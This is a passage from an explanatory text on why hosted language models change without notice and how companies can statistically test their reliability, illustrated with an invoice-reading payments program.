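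A program that depends on the old format breaks when the format changes, even if the model's answer is still correct. If the invoice model starts returning "Total: €1,240.00" instead of "1240.00", the payments program may reject every answer, and clerks would have to take over until a programmer fixed it. It would be worse if the model switched to the continental style and wrote "1.240" for one thousand two hundred and forty. The program might accept this as one euro and 24 cents, and the company would pay the wrong amount even though the model had read the invoice correctly.

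Some of the difference between two versions may also be ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the same version again in their 2023 study, one model gave a different answer 2.8% of the time and the other 7.0%. A developer who compares single answers from March and June will see about that much change even if the model has stayed the same.

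OpenAI offered the March and June models as separate dated versions, so developers who had chosen the March version kept it for the time being. OpenAI switched those who used the general model name to the new version. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had become worse, but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that "changes in completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months" (Willison, 2023).

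### Faults and changes around an unchanged model

A provider can change a model's answers without changing its weights. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse, according to InfoQ's (2025) summary of the company's postmortem. One fault sent requests to servers set up for texts of a different length, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. A wrong setting on another group of servers corrupted some outputs from three models, including Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. The third fault, in a compiler, disrupted the step that picks out the most probable text fragments and affected Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, for almost two weeks.

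Anthropic runs Claude on several makes of hardware, and each fault produced different symptoms on different machines, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. There is no reason to doubt this, but a customer whose invoice went through a faulty server still got the bad answer. Pinning the model version would not have helped, because the customer was already getting the right model.

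In April 2026 Anthropic published a second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the problem was in products built on the models, chiefly Claude Code, a programming assistant. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Users preferred the slower, better answers, so Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April.

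On 26 March Anthropic's engineers tried to save users money by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, and the assistant was forgetful and repetitive until 10 April. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

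None of this affected the API, which other companies' programs use to call the models directly, so the payments program would have been safe. A program built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit that shares software with Claude Code, would have been affected. The payments company could also make such mistakes itself, for example by adding a sentence to its own prompt.

Anthropic was slow to find the causes even though it controlled every part of the system and had users' reports from early March. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. Finding its cause took more than a week, and a customer who sees only outputs is unlikely to do better.

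### One test repeated over thirteen months

Facchini examined how long a test result stays true of a hosted model. The model was given a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, and had to decide whether an investment fund should invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, so any consistent difference in the amounts showed a bias. Each run of a model took 5,400 requests. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 requests in all.

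Only one of the four models in the first round was still available in the same way a year later. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, and Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411 the day before. In May, Together AI had removed the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 from the hosting service that Facchini used. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the pinned name "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", but announced in October that it would stop doing so in January 2027.

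GPT-4.1 is the most informative case, because Facchini sent it the same prompts in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average than other founders. In 2026 the gap was about €13,000. Measured in standard deviations, the usual spread of the amounts, the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.37. Five weeks after the September 2026 test it was 0.38, so it changed about ten times as much over the year as over those five weeks. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations over white Americans in 2025 and none in 2026.

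The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is good but not overwhelming. Facchini measured nine such effects, and a joint test found a shift in the overall pattern that chance would produce about five times in a thousand. No single effect passed the strictest test, which accounts for the number of comparisons and for the founders having only 36 different names. In 2025, Facchini's program also did not record which model the provider reported using. Nobody can tell from the outputs alone whether OpenAI altered its servers or replaced the model.

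Other models' results changed within five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although the model's name stayed the same. The preference of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to halve, but it had varied almost as much within a single run, so Facchini attributes the change to instability. Three of the six models that Facchini retested in October showed no reliable change. Facchini retested each model only once, so it is unclear how much variation is normal.

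Replacing the models also changed the results. DeepSeek's new model funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often than others, compared with seven points for its predecessor. Among funded founders, the gap in amounts fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so a fund that looked only at the amounts would have thought the bias was fading. Yet all 16 runs on the original pitch favoured elite founders to some degree. If invoice reading behaves the same way, a weakness such as misreading handwriting may persist from one model to the next, but the old model's error rate won't apply to the new one.

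### Notice periods and contracts

Facchini also read the public documents and terms of the five providers and Together AI, as they stood on 29 October 2026. The notice they say they will give before withdrawing a generally available model varies widely.

| Company | Stated notice | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1 got 3 months |
| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash got about 3½ months |
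| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411 got 3 months |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | The documents give only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 will stay until at least September 2027 |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case.

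These notice periods are in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay stable, and all of them reserve the right to change or end the service. Mistral comes closest to a promise, agreeing to give "reasonable" notice before discontinuing something, but it doesn't specify a number of days. Anthropic's 60 days do not appear in its commercial terms. Facchini read only public documents, so a large customer may be able to negotiate something better, but a company that signs up online can only leave if the model it tested is withdrawn or changed.

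### Pinned versions and records

The easiest precaution is to call a pinned version of a model. General names, or aliases, switch to newer models over time, and Mistral warns that this can affect users without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a test in which Kirgis and colleagues called ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a name that OpenAI can redirect. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) list failing to pin a version and leaving the temperature unset among nine poor practices in programs that call models. They found at least one of the nine in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects.

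A pinned version protects against planned replacement only until the provider retires it. GPT-4.1 will be retired 21 months after its release. Pinning also leaves much of what affects an answer free to change. Among the providers that Facchini studied, only Anthropic promises without qualification that a pinned model will stay the same, and that promise doesn't cover servers, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, Anthropic returned its Fable 5 model to service with unchanged weights and a new safety filter. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its servers a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output.

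Facchini therefore recommends that companies record which model answered each request. The payments program would store the model name it requested, the model name the provider returned, the time, the exact prompt and the output. This record can't prevent an error, but it reduces the number of outputs the company has to check afterwards. Suppose the company learned in mid-September that a fault had affected its model from 25 August to 2 September. It could have clerks check the roughly 3,000 invoices from those nine days for about €6,000. Without the dates and model names, it would not know which invoices to check.

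The record is only as reliable as the model name the provider returns. In Facchini's test, Claude Fable 5.1's answers changed while the returned name stayed the same. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and customers would have had to read a changelog to learn of the switch.

### Running a model with published weights

Facchini's argument about expiring tests does not apply to a company that runs published weights on its own machines, because no provider can change the model. The company can also use the repeatable routines in SGLang to get identical answers to identical requests, though the model will run more slowly.

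Even with frozen weights, Thinking Machines Lab notes, a different graphics processor or a new version of the numerical software may produce different results, even if each set-up is consistent with itself. The company would therefore have to keep the same hardware and software for years, or repeat its tests whenever it replaced either. It would also have to find server faults like those of August 2025 itself, probably with fewer engineers than the provider has and no complaints from other customers to alert it. Suppliers will also go on changing their invoice layouts, which the company can't prevent.

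### Tests that block an update

Companies usually test a new version of an ordinary library before they adopt it. Chishti and colleagues propose doing the same for hosted models. The company first writes down what the model must do, with a measurable threshold for each requirement. It then sorts its test cases by the kind of damage a failure would cause, and runs each case several times. If any category falls below its threshold, the company holds the update until somebody has reviewed it.

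For the payments program, the categories might be handwritten bills, invoices that show both a total and an amount due, credit notes, and foreign tax rules. Separate categories matter because the average can improve while one category gets worse. Suppose 5% of the test invoices are handwritten. If a new model's error rate rises from 2% to 10% on those and falls from 2% to 1% on the rest, its overall error rate falls from 2% to 1.45%, but the small firms that write their bills by hand would have five times as many wrong payments.

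Chishti and colleagues tried the method on 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times by hand. Security-related code mostly stayed stable from model to model, but structured data did not. One model wrapped its output in extra labels, and another wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change in Anthropic's servers, but with so few runs, ordinary sampling could explain the failure just as well. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how to tell whether a set of prompts covers enough of what matters.

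A test can block an update only if the company can keep using the old version while it tests the new one. This is possible while the provider offers both versions under pinned names, but not after it shuts down the old one. If the provider changes its servers without notice, the new behaviour is already in use when the test runs. A failed test can then only alert the company, which needs somewhere else to send its invoices, such as a second provider or its clerks.

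### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Statistical tests can detect some changes that a provider doesn't announce. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester rejects only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. The power of a test is the chance that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for customers who rent a model with published weights from a hosting company. The host can save money by substituting a cheaper model or by quantising the original, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, the host's service produces each possible answer with the same probability as a genuine copy that the tester runs.

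The tester sends the host 100 ordinary prompts, one request each, and runs every prompt 100 times on the genuine copy. The tester scores each answer by how unlikely its words are according to the genuine model, then ranks the host's answer among the genuine copy's 100 answers to the same prompt. If the null hypothesis is true, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest. The tester rejects it if chance would produce ranks this uneven less than 5% of the time.

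The test reliably detected hidden instructions that switched off a model's safeguards, and it often detected quantisation to four bits per weight. It mostly missed quantisation to eight bits. For two of the three models with eight-bit weights, its average power was about 5%, which is what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate achieves by chance. Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a host that knows the method and sends suspicious prompts to the genuine model.

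Honest hosts choose their own temperatures, discourage repetition or add instructions, often without saying so, and a test against one reference copy may mistake these choices for fraud. Mei and colleagues therefore use a broader null hypothesis, that the advertised model produced all the answers under one of a set of legitimate settings. Their test needs 200 requests, which cost less than 16 US cents, and a few minutes on a graphics processor.

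For each answer, the tester uses the advertised model's weights to calculate

z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √Σσ²

Here s measures how surprising a fragment is to the advertised model, H is the surprise expected at that point, σ² is its variance, and the sums run over all the fragments in the answer. A high z means the model would seldom write such a text. The tester picks the temperature at which the 200 scores sum closest to zero, because a host's own settings tend to shift all the answers together, while answers from another model tend to stand out individually. The tester then counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than about five to eight, depending on the set-up.

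Mei and colleagues' test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a different model answered one request in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The rank-based test, which they adapted to the same broad null hypothesis, detected nothing at that substitution rate. But Mei and colleagues' own test almost completely missed one deployment of the advertised model's previous release. When the answers were long, it detected the older release at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers coming from that release. The experiments also used written prompts, so the results don't show whether two models that write alike interpret photographs equally well.

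Neither test works on a closed model such as Claude or GPT, because the tester needs the genuine weights. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead compare a service with its own past. In effect, they test whether its answers to certain prompts have the same probabilities as before. They choose prompts for which the two most likely fragments are equally likely, as "Queens" and "New York City" nearly were in the Feynman experiment. Even a small change to the model then shifts how often each one appears. The method needs only the returned text, costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones, and worked on most of the services they tried. It can't show that the service was running the advertised model to begin with.

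The payments company could run a test of this kind every day as an inexpensive alarm. The alarm would not show whether the model now reads invoices better or worse, since the provider may have fixed a fault or introduced one. To find out, the company has to send the model invoices whose correct fields it already knows, and enough of them to detect errors that may be rare.

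## What repeated testing can establish

Suppose clerks have recorded the correct fields of the test invoices and everyone accepts their answers, so each of the model's outputs is clearly right or wrong. The error count then supports a claim about how likely the model is to fail, but only under assumptions about where the test invoices came from and what happens after the test.

### A test with no errors

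If the failure probability is p, the model gets one randomly drawn invoice right with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The formula for n invoices assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that an error on one invoice doesn't change the chance of an error on another. A model that misreads 1% of invoices would get through 300 without an error only about 5% of the time. If a model does get through 300, either its failure probability is below 1% or it had less than a 1 in 20 chance of doing so.

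Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At €2 for each invoice that a clerk has to read, the company can work out what each claim would cost:

| Failure probability to rule out | Wrong invoices a month at that rate | Error-free tests needed | Clerks' time |
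|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | about 60 | €120 |
| 1% | 100 | about 300 | €600 |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 3,000 | €6,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | about 30,000 | €60,000 |
| 1 in 120,000 | 1 a year | about 360,000 | €720,000 |

A model that processes all 3,000 test invoices correctly could still get ten wrong a month. Promising the finance director no more than one error a year would require testing the model on three years' worth of invoices, which would cost three times as much as processing a year's invoices by hand.

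The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular model is good, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) prefer to include such prior beliefs in the calculation. If a tester initially considers every failure probability equally likely, then after n clean tests the chance that the next one fails is 1/(n + 2). After 300 clean invoices, that chance is about 0.33%, a third of the upper bound, and the chance that the next 300 will all be free of errors is about 50%.

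A test that allows no errors is also hard to pass. To show that it misreads no more than about one invoice in 1,000, a model might have to read 3,000 in a row correctly. A model that misreads one in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of doing so, while one that misreads one in 10,000 has about a 75% chance.

The bound applies to the whole mix of invoices, and the test provides much weaker evidence about any one kind. If 5% of the company's invoices are handwritten, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Reading all 15 correctly rules out only failure probabilities above 18% for handwritten invoices. A useful bound for that category requires testing more of them.

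### Tests that contain errors

Most tests of a useful size turn up some errors. The company then needs a confidence interval, a range of success rates that fit the results reasonably well. The interval in most textbooks shrinks to a single point when there are no errors, which is absurd after 20 tests. The Wilson interval avoids this. If the observed success rate over n tests is p̂, it runs between the two values of

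(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the model misreads 3 invoices out of 300, the interval for its failure probability runs from 0.34% to 2.9%, or from 34 to 290 wrong invoices a month. That is a wide range, but all of it lies below the 5% at which the model would cost as much as the clerks.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the interval to choose among three verdicts. The tester first sets a required success rate. The model passes if the whole interval is at or above that rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Suppose the requirement is 85% and the model succeeds in 45 of 50 tests. The interval is 78.6% to 95.7%, so the result is inconclusive even though the model scored 90%. With 90 successes in 100 tests, the lower end rises to 82.6%, and the result is still inconclusive. With 180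 in 200, the interval is 85.1% to 93.4%, and the model passes.

A tester who keeps adding tests until the interval clears the requirement gives a bad model several chances to pass by luck. Abraham Wald's sequential test, which Bhardwaj also adapts, is designed for checking results repeatedly. After every run, the tester compares how well the results fit an acceptable success rate and an unacceptable one, and stops when the evidence for either is strong enough. Suppose the two rates are 90% and 80%, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a good model and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one. A test of fixed size needs about 100 runs. Bhardwaj gives averages of 52 and 34 runs for the sequential test, depending on which rate is true, but Wald's formulas give about 54 in both cases, which is still almost half fewer than the fixed-size test needs.

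### Small differences between two models

Comparing two models takes more tests than people expect. If one model misreads 2% of invoices and another 1%, a company needs to test each on about 2,300 invoices to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It can use fewer if it gives both models the same invoices and looks at the ones that only one model read correctly.

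Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated. They tested agents, which are programs that let a model work through a task in several steps using tools such as a search command. Each agent tried to fix the same 500 faults in open-source programs ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts across all agents. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and the temperature setting. Most papers run each agent only once, which could show a three-point improvement where there was none.

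The typical standard deviation between scores was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes through the 500 tasks for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of passes needed because random variation shrinks only with the square root of that number.

Repeating those 500 tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether they resemble anyone else's. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty in its results for 507 business tasks, which each model attempted 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of its attempts. To see how much that figure depended on the choice of tasks, the researchers repeatedly drew new sets at random from the 507, and got an interval of 43.1% to 49.4% despite more than 10,000 attempts. A developer who can afford 3,000 tests would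 therefore do better to test 3,000 different invoices than to test 300 invoices ten times each.

### Success on every run

Repeated testing can show whether a model fails on the same inputs each time. Suppose two models both read 90% of invoices correctly. The first always reads the same 90% correctly and always misreads the rest, while the second has a 90% chance of reading any invoice correctly on each attempt. If the company sent each invoice ten times, the first model would get all ten readings right for 90% of the invoices. The second would do so for about 35%, which is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times.

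Pass^k is the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The more optimistic measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. To estimate pass^k for a task, a tester calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If eight of ten runs succeed, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 62%.

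The share of tasks an agent solves at least once can be much higher than the share it solves every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, had an agent built on GPT-5 carry out tasks on a computer desktop. It solved about 78% of them at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% all ten times. Removing the randomness helped two smaller models but made a third model worse. Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. An invoice prompt that doesn't specify whether the company wants the total or the amount due could also lead to inconsistent results.

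Newer models show the same gap on hard tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the business tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 17.6% every time. Claude Opus 5 did best, solving 47.5% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success but second on this measure, with 46.9%. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks, Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5, though Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on more tasks. Opus 5.5 is the better choice for someone who can make several attempts and recognise the good one, and Astra is better for someone who gets one attempt.

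The payments program sends each invoice once, so its losses depend on the average error rate, not on pass^k. Repeated tests can still help the company tell random errors from systematic ones.

The multiplication also applies to a task with several steps. Suppose the company replaces its simple program with an agent that takes ten steps to process an invoice, such as reading it, looking up the supplier and finding the order, and gets each step right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the whole task correctly about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). To reach 98% overall, it would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time. Without independence, the overall success rate could be anything from 80%, if no two errors ever fall on the same invoice, to 98%, if all the errors fall on the same few difficult invoices. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes could do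 better still. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) used repeated runs to test whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. The results suggest that it does not for some leading models, but the finding depends on which tasks the analysis includes.

### Reliability measured separately from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate leaves out most of what engineers mean by reliability. They took four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, and measured them with twelve metrics. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches and work with files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service.

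| Dimension | Metrics | How the team measured them | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same use of resources | Five runs of each task, at temperature zero where possible | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Success despite tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Success rate with the disturbance divided by the rate without it | Most models already coped with faults and formats; rewording still hurt some, with modest gains |
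| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination, or higher confidence on tasks that succeed; the Brier score, which combines the two | The agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule; severity of the violations | GPT-4o judged the record of each run | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds still the most common |

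The score for consistent outcomes is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is a task's success rate over the five runs. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would get a good average.

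They found that over 24 months accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Princeton's page *Agent: GPT-5.5* lists that model's scores on the two sets of tasks as 0.95 and 0.97 for robustness, but 0.61 and 0.84 for consistency.

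Comparing consistency with accuracy needs some care because they measure different things. A model that fails the same way every time is perfectly consistent. In the tracker's table, the least accurate agent, which solved 17% of its tasks, scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while an agent that solved 71% scored 0.71. A model can therefore become less consistent as its accuracy rises from very low to fairly high. The results on confidence and safety are easier to interpret, and newer models did improve on both. The evidence is also thin in places. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

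Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, and this matters to the user. If a model fails on a known kind of task, the user can send those tasks elsewhere, but nobody can plan around failures that occur at random. This difference would disappear if models were always right, since they would then also be consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but point out that current agents are far from that level of accuracy.

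Later tests on other tasks support the finding about consistency. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents attempted each of 50 tasks five times. They completed 24 of the tasks at least once, but only 12 every time. The average score hardly changed between runs because lower scores on some tasks offset higher scores on others. None of these test sets involves reading invoices, which is much easier than most of their tasks, so their failure rates don't apply to the payments program.

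*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers use measures like those of Rabanser and colleagues, set a minimum for each before the runs begin, and not combine them into one score. The company could likewise decide in advance how many errors it will accept in each of the four fields, so that accurate dates can't make up for wrong totals.

Rabanser and colleagues don't claim to measure reliability in the classical sense, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. That requires an operational profile, an estimate of which inputs the system will receive and how often. No such profile exists for an agent that may encounter any web page or instruction. It is easier to estimate one for the payments program, because it does one narrow task and last year's invoices are a good guide to those it will process.

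### Rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates far below any in the company's table. The best-known requirement is that each possible failure that could destroy an aircraft occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains where this figure comes from. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has about 100 such possible failures, and none is to occur in the life of the fleet, the limit for each must be about 100 times stricter than once in ten million hours.

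Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to confirm such a figure. Their example is a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, so its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Testers running ten copies day and night would wait 114,155 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure is too little evidence for a good estimate. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by their own method. A tester with no prior belief about a system must see it run for a billion hours without failing to have even odds that it will run for another billion.

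Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because testing finds the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures and repairs in one military control system, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use.

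Engineers hoped to reduce the testing needed by writing several versions of a program and using the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million inputs, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that showing joint failures to be rare enough would take as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid.

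Rushby puts the practical limit of testing at about one failure in 10,000 uses. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear regulators set the same limit, and their guidelines never assumed a lower failure rate for safety-critical software. By the 3/n rule, showing that rate takes 30,000 tests without a failure. The payments company could just about run that many, with three months of invoices and €60,000, if nothing changed in the meantime.

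### Where the assumptions fail

All these figures depend on the test invoices being a random sample of what the company will receive. Suppose the model misreads 10% of handwritten invoices and 0.5% of the rest. If the testers use only printed invoices, they will measure an error rate of 0.5%. If 5% of the company's invoices are handwritten, the true rate is about 1%. If the company then takes on many small suppliers and the handwritten share grows to 20%, the rate rises to 2.4%, even though the model hasn't changed. The company can allow for this by measuring the error rate for each kind of invoice separately and weighting the results by the current mix.

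Repeated testing can't establish how reliably a model handles difficulties nobody thought to include in the tests. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares success on clean tasks with success on the same tasks with hazards added to the agents' surroundings. The success rate of the five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks but first on the tasks with hazards, so a buyer who relied on the clean results would have chosen a model that handled the hazards less well.

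A developer can also spoil a good sample by using it twice. If she finds six errors, rewrites the prompt and runs the same invoices again, a perfect score shows only that the new prompt works on those invoices. She needs a fresh sample to claim anything about others. Answers can also leak into a test. The Princeton team found that its agents could reach the answers to GAIA in a file on the test machine and on public websites. An invoice test would have the same flaw if the file names contained the amounts.

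Test results are not independent when the invoices resemble one another. Suppose the company takes 300 invoices from ten suppliers, and the model either reads a supplier's layout correctly every time or gets it wrong every time. The company has then run only ten independent tests, so a perfect score rules out failure probabilities above 26%, rather than above 1%. Sending one invoice 300 times provides even weaker evidence. Testing everything in one afternoon has a similar weakness, because a temporary fault in the provider's servers could affect all the results or none. A sample spread over many suppliers and several weeks is much better evidence.

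Testing on random samples doesn't measure the risk from an attacker, who chooses the input. A model might misread one invoice layout in 100,000, which would hardly matter if layouts varied by chance. But a dishonest supplier who finds that layout can use it on every bill, or can hide an instruction to the model in pale text that a clerk wouldn't notice. Because the provider sells the same model to everyone, the supplier can rent it and try variations until one works. Rabanser and colleagues don't measure such attacks. The company can hire people to attack its program and repair the weaknesses they find, but it can't work out the probability of a successful attack from the attempts that fail.

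Finally, the model may drift after the test. The company could repeat the full test after every announced change, at €6,000 for each 3,000 invoices, or it could have clerks check 100 random invoices a month for €200. If the failure probability jumped from 0.1% to 2%, a monthly sample would have an 87% chance of containing at least one error. The clerks would probably miss a rise to 0.3%. The company can combine the monthly samples to get a tighter bound on the failure probability, but only while it has good reason to think that neither the model nor the mix of invoices has changed.

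### How low a rate the company needs

Few programs have to be as reliable as aircraft software, for which testing looks hopeless. The standard for a new system is often how well people do the same task now. Littlewood and Strigini, who are highly sceptical that testing can establish very low failure rates, give the example of a surgical robot. Surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk to patients.

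Clerks make mistakes too. Suppose they get 1% of invoices wrong and each mistake costs the usual €40. Processing an invoice by hand then costs an average of €2.40, and the model is cheaper as long as its failure probability is below 6%. The company can establish that with about 50 tests without an error, or with 300 tests that contain a handful of errors. On these assumptions, an afternoon of testing can justify using a hosted model.

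Comparing a model's error rate with the clerks' is fair only if their errors cost about the same. A clerk who mistypes a total today will probably type it correctly next month, while a model may repeat a tax error on every invoice from one supplier. A clerk would also probably question an €84,000 bill from a firm that usually charges a tenth of that. The company should therefore compare the errors as well as the rates, and measure its clerks' rate on the same invoices, which few companies do.

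On a large invoice, such as one for €8,400, a €2 check is worth its cost unless the chance of a tenfold overpayment is below 1 in 37,800. To show by testing that the chance is lower, the company would need about 113,000 error-free tests on large invoices, which is more than the number of invoices of all sizes it handles in eleven months. Checking every large payment is therefore cheaper than running enough tests to show that the checks are unnecessary.

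## Judging answers when no reference answer exists

The error counts so far came from comparing the model's fields with a clerk's reading. At €2 an invoice, the company can afford that for a few thousand documents, but other tasks have no such reference. Suppose the finance director also wants the model to summarise each new supplier contract in half a page and advise whether to sign it. Two good summaries of a 40-page contract may not share a single sentence, so a program can't mark a summary by matching it against another, and two lawyers may disagree about which clauses it should include. Advice is even harder to judge, because the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the advice was sound.

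### The test oracle problem

A "test oracle" is a way to tell whether a test's output is right. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if no oracle exists for them or if using one would be too hard in practice. Many useful programs fall into this group, since people often write programs to get answers they don't already have.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues call an oracle sound if every output it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct output. The sorting contract gives an oracle that is both, but testers generally have to use oracles that lack one or both properties. An unsound oracle produces what *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a miss, where the tester believes a faulty program passed, while an incomplete one produces false alarms. When no automatic oracle is good enough,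 a person has to judge. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, only 56 dealt with that situation, while 317 covered oracles based on formal specifications.

### Properties that every right answer has

A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know rules it must satisfy. For example, the supplier on an invoice must be in the company's register, and the tax can't be a larger share of the total than the highest legal rate allows. The company can check all 120,000 of last year's outputs against such rules without paying a clerk. If 90 of a month's 10,000 outputs break a rule that has no exceptions, the model got at least 90 invoices wrong.

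That figure is only a minimum, because a total copied from the wrong line will usually satisfy every rule. Rules can also have exceptions that their author forgot. For example, a rule that the total must be positive would wrongly flag a credit note with a negative total.

A program can check that every amount, date and name in a contract summary also appears in the contract. This catches invented figures, but it still passes a summary that assigns a real penalty to the wrong party or leaves out the clause that automatically renews the contract for five years.

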